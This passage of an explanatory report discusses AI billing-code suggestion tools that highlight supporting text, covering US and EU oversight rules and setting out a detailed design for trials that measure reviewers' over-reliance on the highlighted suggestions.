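The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as devices, but generally not software that only assigns billing codes. FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator* quotes section 520(o)(1)(A) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, including "claims or billing information". FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* lists software that determines ICD billing codes among its examples. (It still names ICD-9, the previous version.)

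Decision support for diagnosis or treatment falls under a different exclusion, section 520(o)(1)(E), which has four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health care professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The fourth condition, the most relevant to highlights, is that the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

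FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on January 29, 2026, explains this condition partly by reference to automation bias, including omission errors. It recommends telling users how the developers built and validated the software, and showing them relevant patient information, including missing or unexpected data. A highlight would supply only a small part of this information. FDA also considers software for urgent decisions to fail the condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

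The law's test therefore suits highlights quite well, but it does not apply to tools that only suggest billing codes. This exclusion is reasonable if a wrong code affects only money, but harder to defend if the code then appears in the patient's list of diagnoses, where another doctor may act on it.

Some software both suggests billing codes and tells the doctor, for example, that a patient may have undiagnosed heart failure. FDA assesses each function separately. The second function would count as a device unless it met all four conditions. The guidance is not binding, so doubtful cases depend on the statute.

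### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of this bias, and disregard or override its output. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

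Coding tools probably fall outside these provisions in most cases. A system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, as some medical devices do, or a safety component of one. It can also count as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes deciding who is eligible for public health care and setting prices for health insurance, but not suggesting codes for a hospital's bills or statistics. A coding tool that also recommends diagnoses for patient care could be a medical device, and an AI system that an insurer uses to set individual premiums from coded diagnoses could fall under Annex III.

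A recent amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes a broader reading less likely. It narrows the meaning of "safety component" and states that software meant solely for user assistance, efficiency or automation does not serve a safety function. It also softens the duty to train staff. Organizations that use AI, including hospitals with low-risk tools, must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it but need not ensure that staff reach a set level.

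According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed most duties for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have begun on August 2. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new dates:

- December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III;
- August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

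As of October 2026, therefore, the duty to design for human oversight does not yet apply even to the systems it covers.

### Who answers for the code

In practice, several people share responsibility for the codes, and none of them can check everything. Hospitals and vendors often present human review as the safeguard because a person decides whether to accept the software's suggestions.

| Who | What they answer for | What they may be unable to check |
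|---|---|---|
| Doctor who signs the note | The diagnoses in it | Whether the codes follow the rules |
| Professional coder | Whether the record supports the code | What happened at the visit |
| Hospital or health plan | The claim it submits | Every record behind its claims |
| Vendor | Its contract, and any false claims it knowingly causes | What reviewers do with each suggestion |

Time is the most obvious limit. In the Scandinavian trial, coders with the tool spent a median of about 122 seconds on long notes, which averaged 307 words and came with five to seven suggestions. At 240 words a minute, reading such a note takes 77 seconds, which leaves about 45 seconds for everything else, or roughly seven seconds per suggestion. A full hospital record of 20,000 words would take 83 minutes to read. Under American guidelines, coders should review the entire record, but a hospital that expects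 a case every six minutes makes that impossible for a record of this length.

It might still be reasonable for coders to skip most of the record if the hospital knew how often this led to errors and openly accepted that error rate. The problem arises when the hospital sets the pace, counts each click as a careful review and then blames the coder for a mistake. A signature records who approved the code, but it is little evidence of whether that person had a fair chance to find the error.

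Reviewers also need the authority to reject diagnoses. According to the government, doctors at Kaiser warned that the added diagnoses were false claims, and the company's own compliance office identified the problem, but the practice continued. Former employees brought the whistleblower lawsuits. If these allegations are true, some people inside the company had enough information to recognize the errors, and more highlights would not have helped them because the obstacle was management.

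The Vohra settlement places more responsibility on the people who control the process. For five years, the company must pay an independent organization to review its claims and health information systems, and its executives and owners must certify compliance every year. A hospital could adopt similar checks without waiting for a fraud accusation. It could have outsiders test both the software's suggestions and the coders' decisions, and make a named executive responsible for the results.

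## How to test whether highlights improve decisions

To test whether highlights improve decisions, researchers need to show reviewers the same suggestions with and without highlights and count each kind of mistake separately. The published coding trials changed the codes along with the highlights, so their results don't show which change affected decisions. A better study could start with copies of old records, where researchers control which suggestions are wrong, and later move to ordinary work.

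### Five ways to show the same record

Reviewers would code records in five conditions:

- unaided, with only the record and a code search;
- with suggested codes but no highlights;
- with the same codes and the model's highlights;
- with the same codes and uninformative highlights, which mark words that have no bearing on the code;
- with the model's highlights but no named codes, so that a reviewer sees "pneumonia" marked and has to find the code.

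| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Suggestions alone and unaided coding | The effect of naming codes |
| Model highlights and suggestions alone | The whole effect of adding highlights |
| Model highlights and uninformative highlights | The effect of which words the system marks |
| Uninformative highlights and suggestions alone | The effect of having any marks at all |
| Highlights without a code and unaided coding | The effect of marks on what reviewers read and record |
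| Model highlights and highlights without a code | The effect of naming a code beside the marks |

The comparison in the second row addresses the main question. Researchers should choose it as their main test before they start, because five conditions give ten possible pairs, and one of those may well differ by chance. The other rows help explain the result. Suppose reviewers accept 60% of wrong suggestions without highlights, 75% with the model's highlights and 74% with uninformative ones. Then almost any highlighted phrase seems enough to persuade them. If acceptance stays at 60% with uninformative highlights, the particular words the model highlights must explain the rise to 75%.

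Uninformative highlights are hard to design. If the software marks words like "the" and "was", reviewers will notice within a few notes and ignore every mark. It could instead mark a medical phrase of similar length from the same note, such as "knee pain" for a suggestion of pneumonia, once an expert has confirmed that the phrase doesn't support the code. But an irrelevant phrase may still make careful reviewers doubt a code they would otherwise have accepted. Model highlights might therefore lead to better decisions than uninformative ones only because the uninformative ones make decisions worse, so the study also needs suggestions with no highlights.

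Researchers could add a sixth condition in which a second model marks the most convincing passage it can find for each code. This would test whether faithful highlights expose more errors than merely plausible ones.

### Planting wrong and missing suggestions

Reviewers adjust to how often a tool is wrong. If half the suggestions are wrong, they will check everything, and the study won't show how they behave with a tool they mostly trust. The simplest way to get realistic errors is to run the tool on records it never trained on and use the mistakes it makes.

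Such mistakes tend to fall in difficult records, which reviewers might get wrong anyway. Researchers can control for difficulty by preparing two versions of some records. For example, one version could suggest J15.1, the correct code for pneumonia due to *Pseudomonas*, and the other J18.9, unspecified pneumonia. Half the reviewers see each version, so the record is equally difficult for both groups. If the model is a classifier, the wrong code can have a genuine highlight too, because attribution methods can score the words in a note for any code on the model's list. The wrong code should be one to which the model gave a fairly high probability, since otherwise the highlight might be empty and reveal the error.

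Researchers can simulate a missed suggestion by deleting a correct code and its highlight. Some of the deleted codes should be ones the tool normally suggests, because Levy and colleagues found that clinicians searched less when the system missed something they expected it to recognize. When Levy and colleagues removed a label, they did so for every instance of the term, so the system had a consistent weakness that users could in principle learn.

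If a reviewer sees 20 records with ten suggestions each, and 85% of the suggestions are correct, only 30 will be wrong. Adding more wrong suggestions would produce more data per hour, but it would also make reviewers warier than they are at work. The practice records should have the same error rate as the real ones. Levy and colleagues arranged their training this way so that clinicians could form an accurate idea of what the system did well and badly.

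Planted errors must never reach a patient's record or a bill. Reviewers should therefore work on anonymized copies of records whose bills the hospital has already settled, using software that isn't connected to the hospital's systems. The researchers should tell reviewers that some suggestions are wrong, but not how many. They should label the resulting codes as study data so that nobody uses them to train a model.

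The copies need to include the whole record, because the evidence against a highlighted code may be in another document.

### A reference standard with more than one right answer

Competent coders often disagree, so a single coder's list would make some sound decisions look like mistakes. At least three experts should first code each record independently, without seeing any suggestions. The researchers then combine the experts' codes with the tool's suggestions and every code that participants recorded, and hide where each one came from. The experts put each code into one of three groups:

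- **required**, if a complete list must include it or an accepted alternative;
- **defensible**, if a coder may include it or leave it out;
- **wrong**.

In the audit by Shing and colleagues, coders had to write down a reason whenever they called a code indefensible. A trial should copy this rule because it makes rejecting a code out of habit harder. The "required" group would also let the trial detect wrongly omitted codes, which the audit did not cover. Either of the two constipation codes in the audit's example could meet the same requirement, so replacing one with the other would not be an error.

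Levy and colleagues also allowed several correct labels for a phrase. When a participant chose a label outside the reference standard, the researchers checked it without knowing who had chosen it or in which condition, and added it if it was correct. They excluded phrases whose label was ambiguous. This makes scoring simpler, but reviewers may follow the tool most readily when the answer is unclear, so a coding trial should keep such cases and report them separately.

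The experts should record how often they agreed before discussing their differences. If they still disagree about some codes afterwards, the researchers can calculate the results twice, first treating the disputed codes as wrong and then as defensible. If highlights look harmful in only one calculation, the trial has not settled whether they are harmful.

### What to measure

Let $W$ be the wrong suggestions for the records a reviewer coded, $R$ the required codes that the tool suggests, $M$ the required codes that it misses, and $F$ the codes on the reviewer's final lists. Vertical bars give the number of codes in a set, and $R \setminus F$ means the codes in $R$ that are not in $F$. The three main outcomes are

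$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{|W \cap F|}{|W|}, \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{|R \setminus F|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{missed additions} = \frac{|M \setminus F|}{|M|}$$

Over-reliance here is the share of wrong suggestions that end up on the final list. If a reviewer sees 30 wrong suggestions and records 18 of them, over-reliance is 60%. Because this measure uses final codes rather than clicks, researchers can calculate the same share for reviewers who saw no suggestions. If those reviewers record 10% of the same wrong codes, the tool accounts for about 50 of the 60 percentage points.

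Average coding times can mislead because a few records take very long. A ratio based on logarithms is less sensitive to them:

$$\text{time ratio} = \exp\bigl(\overline{\ln t_{\text{with}}} - \overline{\ln t_{\text{without}}}\bigr)$$

Here $t$ is the time from opening a record to saving its codes, and the bars are averages over records. A ratio of 0.9 means that reviewers typically needed 10% less time with highlights. In their trial in Kaohsiung, Dai and colleagues instead excluded the fastest and slowest 2.5% of coding times. That removes lunch breaks, but it may also remove the records that coders checked most thoroughly. Software that logs when the screen is idle could remove only the breaks.

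The last outcome gives more weight to more harmful errors. For $n$ records, with $a_k$ as the harm of wrongly recording code $k$ and $b_k$ as the harm of leaving it out,

$$\text{harm-weighted error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl(\sum_{k \in \text{wrong}_j} a_k + \sum_{k \in \text{missed}_j} b_k\Bigr)$$

For example, a panel might give 8 points to recording a past cancer as a current one and 1 point to choosing an unspecified type of constipation when the record gives the type. A reviewer who makes the cancer error once then scores worse than one who makes three 1-point errors. The panel should set the weights before anyone sees the results. It should also use separate weights for harm to patients and for payment errors, because the error that costs an insurer the most may not harm the patient.

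### When the overall score hides a change

In an invented test of 2,000 suggestions, 85% are correct. Without highlights, reviewers accept 95% of the correct suggestions and 60% of the wrong ones. With highlights, they accept 97% and 75%.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted (of 1,700) | 1,615 | 1,649 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 300) | 180 | 225 |
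| Correct decisions (of 2,000) | 1,735 (86.75%) | 1,724 (86.2%) |

With highlights, reviewers accepted 34 more right codes and 45 more wrong ones, and over-reliance rose by 15 percentage points. The share of correct decisions barely changed, so a study that reported only that share would miss these changes. Highlights would reduce total harm only if rejecting a right code were more than about 1.3 times as harmful as accepting a wrong one (45/34).

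The 60% is deliberately high. Levy's clinicians accepted only 17% of wrong labels, but they could usually recognize the error from a single sentence.

### Better judgment or greater willingness to accept

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, can help explain such a result. It assumes that each suggestion gives the reviewer an impression of how well the record supports the code, and that the reviewer accepts the suggestion if this impression exceeds a threshold. Right suggestions usually make a stronger impression than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. Highlights could make the groups easier to tell apart, or they could lower the threshold, so that the reviewer accepts more of both.

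If $p_R$ and $p_W$ are the shares of right and wrong suggestions that a reviewer accepts, the measures of discrimination ($d'$) and of the bar ($c$) are

$$d' = z(p_R) - z(p_W), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(p_R) + z(p_W)\bigr]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes about 1.96. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means greater willingness to accept. The table gives both measures for the invented result and two other possible results.

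| | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | $d'$ | $c$ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.95 | 86.75% |
| With highlights, as above | 97% | 75% | 1.21 | −1.28 | 86.2% |
| If highlights only lowered the bar | 97% | 69% | 1.39 | −1.19 | 87.1% |
| If highlights improved discrimination | 97% | 50% | 1.88 | −0.94 | 89.95% |

In the invented result, reviewers became more willing to accept suggested codes and slightly worse at telling correct codes from incorrect ones. The greater willingness alone would have raised over-reliance from 60% to 69%, so the other six percentage points come from worse judgment of which codes were correct.

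The third row shows that greater willingness to accept isn't always a mistake. When 85% of suggestions are right, a reviewer who accepts more of them can make more correct decisions overall. The best bar depends on the share of right suggestions, $p$, and on the harm of accepting a wrong code, $h_w$, and of rejecting a right one, $h_r$:

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{(1-p)\,h_w}{p\,h_r}$$

With a $d'$ of 1.39, if accepting a wrong code is as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the best decision criterion is −1.25, so reviewers without highlights, at −0.95, were too strict. If accepting a wrong code is twice as harmful, the best criterion is −0.75, and the same reviewers were too lenient.

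Signal detection assumes that the impressions follow two normal curves of equal width, which may not hold when some wrong codes are obvious and others are nearly right. The formula also fails if a reviewer accepts every correct suggestion, because $z(100\%)$ is infinite. This could easily happen, given that Levy's clinicians accepted over 99% of correct suggestions. A common fix is to add half an acceptance and half a rejection to each reviewer's counts. Signal detection also can't measure missed additions, because there is no suggestion for the reviewer to accept or reject.

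### How many reviewers the study needs

Suppose 15 reviewers code 20 notes each, as in the trial by Chomutare and colleagues, and the correlation between errors on two notes coded by the same person is 0.1. The variance of the estimated error rate then grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 300 notes carry as much information as about 103 independent ones. If the true error rate is 60%, the margin of error grows from 5.5 to 9.4 percentage points.

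| Reviewers | Notes each | Total notes | Equivalent independent notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 300 | 103 |
| 15 | 40 | 600 | 122 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 158 |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 207 |

Recruiting more reviewers is much more effective than doubling the notes per person, which adds little. If the correlation is 0.1, 15 reviewers can never provide more information than 150 independent notes would, however many notes they review. That correlation is an assumption, so researchers should estimate it in a small pilot study.

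By a similar calculation, the main comparison would need about 149 independent wrong suggestions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in over-reliance from 60% to 75%. Suppose each reviewer codes ten records per condition and sees 15 wrong suggestions in them. If different people work with and without highlights, a correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same reviewer raises the requirement to 24 reviewers per group.

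Nine reviewers would be enough if each worked in both conditions, serving as their own comparison, and highlights affected everyone equally. But the effect probably varies between people. In Levy's experiment, the share of wrong labels that people accepted had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. If the effect of highlights varied as much, the study would need 16 reviewers. Thirty would allow for dropouts and the secondary comparisons.

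Differences between records matter too. If everyone codes the same 20 records, the result may depend on a few unusual ones, so each reviewer should get a different selection from a larger pool. The analysis can account for reviewers and records together:

$$z\bigl(P(\text{accept})\bigr) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 r + \beta_2 h + \beta_3 r h + u_i + v_j$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a right suggestion and 0 for a wrong one, $h$ is 1 if the reviewer sees highlights, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ allow for differences between reviewers and between records. $\beta_1$ is the discrimination $d'$ without highlights, and $\beta_3$ is the change in $d'$ that highlights cause. A fuller version would also let the effect of highlights vary between reviewers.

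Time is the main practical obstacle. Dai and colleagues report that certified coders in Taiwan need an average of 22 minutes per inpatient record. At that rate, ten records in each of five conditions would take one person more than 18 hours. It would be more realistic for every reviewer to work with suggestions alone, with model highlights, and in one of the other three conditions, with reviewers split evenly among those three. That would take each reviewer about 11 hours.

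Coders may also need reassurance. Staff on the Scandinavian trial thought recruitment was slow partly because people saw the study as a test of how well they did their normal jobs. The trial offered each participant two cinema tickets. Recruitment would probably go better if a trial guaranteed that employers would never see individual results and paid participants properly for their time.

### Learning, fatigue and pressure

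Reviewers get faster with practice and careless when tired, so half of them should start with highlights and half without. Chomutare and colleagues suggest breaks between conditions to limit carryover, but the order still has to be balanced because people will remember what they have learned. Each reviewer should code a given record only once, either with highlights or without.

Reviewers who get the uninformative highlights should see them last, because seeing irrelevant phrases marked may make them stop trusting the real highlights. The other two extra conditions should also come last to keep the comparison fair. Researchers would then have to estimate the effect of practice from the change between the first two conditions.

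Sessions of about an hour seem long enough. The Scandinavian participants worked for 40 to 60 minutes, and the researchers dropped a planned usability survey because they expected people to be exhausted by then. If the software logs the order of records in each session, researchers can check whether over-reliance rises towards the end.

To test how time pressure changes the effect of highlights, researchers could randomly assign sessions to allow either 22 or 11 minutes per record. Highlights might help most in the 11-minute sessions because they reduce searching, but they might also do the most harm there because a hurried reviewer is less likely to read beyond them.

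The study should include professional coders and physicians, with both beginners and experienced people in each group. But detecting that highlights help physicians ten points more than coders takes about four times as many participants as detecting a ten-point effect overall. A first study should therefore report differences between groups as tentative.

Only a study of physicians coding their own patients' hospital stays during routine work can show whether knowing the patient helps them reject wrong suggestions.

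### From simulation to ordinary work

*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) describes stages that a clinical AI system passes through between the laboratory and routine use. A coding tool could follow these stages quite closely.

The researchers first run a silent evaluation, in which the tool processes current records but nobody sees its suggestions. They compare the suggestions with independently assigned codes to measure how often the tool is wrong at this hospital. If the simulation assumed that 85% of suggestions were right and the real figure is 69%, they should repeat the simulation with the higher error rate before going further.

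In the next stage, a few reviewers use the tool on live records, and a second coder checks every record before the hospital sends the bill. A larger comparison follows only if this goes well. Researchers should not plant errors in live records. They can instead measure mistakes by having independent coders recode a random sample of records, including those where the tool and the reviewer agreed, without seeing the tool's suggestions.

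Dai and colleagues recommend two designs that would separate the effect of a tool from other changes over time. In a stepped-wedge trial, departments start using the tool one after another, in random order, and keep it until all of them have it. During the rollout, some departments have the tool and others don't, so researchers can allow for a busy month or a new coding rule. In a block-randomized trial, the conditions alternate within short periods. For example, each coder might work one week with highlights and one week without in every fortnight, in random order. The block-randomized design suits highlights better because they are easy to switch off again.

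Either trial should avoid the dates when a new code set takes effect. It should also count each hospital stay once. Dai and colleagues note that hospitals submit monthly claims for long stays, so one stay can be coded several times and distort the figures for how often people use the tool.

Long-term use needs its own measurements, because reviewers may check less after months of mostly correct suggestions. Levy and colleagues propose planting occasional errors and alerting people who accept them. In live hospital records, the software would have to catch each wrong code before anyone saved it, and a fault could put a false diagnosis in a patient's record. It would be safer to give reviewers a short set of copied records with known errors every month, followed by feedback. The hospital could then see whether over-reliance was rising, and whether it changed when the vendor updated the model.

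### What to report

Vasey and colleagues wrote the DECIDE-AI guideline for the early live stage, when a small number of people use a system for real decisions. Its checklist has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones, and 151 experts from 18 countries helped develop it. The guideline focuses on usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. For the item on intended use, researchers describe current practice, the intended users and how the system will fit into their work. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the full checklist.

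DECIDE-AI is not a perfect fit for coding. It is meant for systems whose advice affects patient care, and a simulation with old records is outside its scope, although most of the items would still be useful. The experts dropped two proposed items on economic evaluation, which many of them considered a separate matter. Payment is one of the main outcomes for a coding tool, so researchers should also report how many codes reviewers added and removed because of the tool, and how this changed the bill.

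*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, by Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, sets out CONSORT-AI for reports of randomized trials. A companion guideline, SPIRIT-AI, covers trial protocols. Under CONSORT-AI's item on performance errors, researchers report how they identified the AI's errors or explain why they did not look for any. A coding trial that followed it could hardly leave out how often the tool's suggestions were wrong. The item does not cover how often people accepted those wrong suggestions, so researchers would have to choose to report that.

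Many trials do not follow the guideline closely. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined 74 reports of medical trials. Only 36.5% fully met the item on performance errors, 33.8% fully described how people and the AI interacted in handling the input data, and 23% met the item on the system's version. The scoring was somewhat harsh, because Ko and colleagues counted an item as reported only if the article answered every question they had derived from it. They also had not validated those questions.

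Ko and colleagues also point out that CONSORT-AI predates the widespread use of generative models and does not cover the instructions given to a language model or the settings that control its output. The report of a coding trial should include both, along with the method and threshold used to produce the highlights. Without these details, another hospital could buy the same model and show its reviewers quite different highlights.
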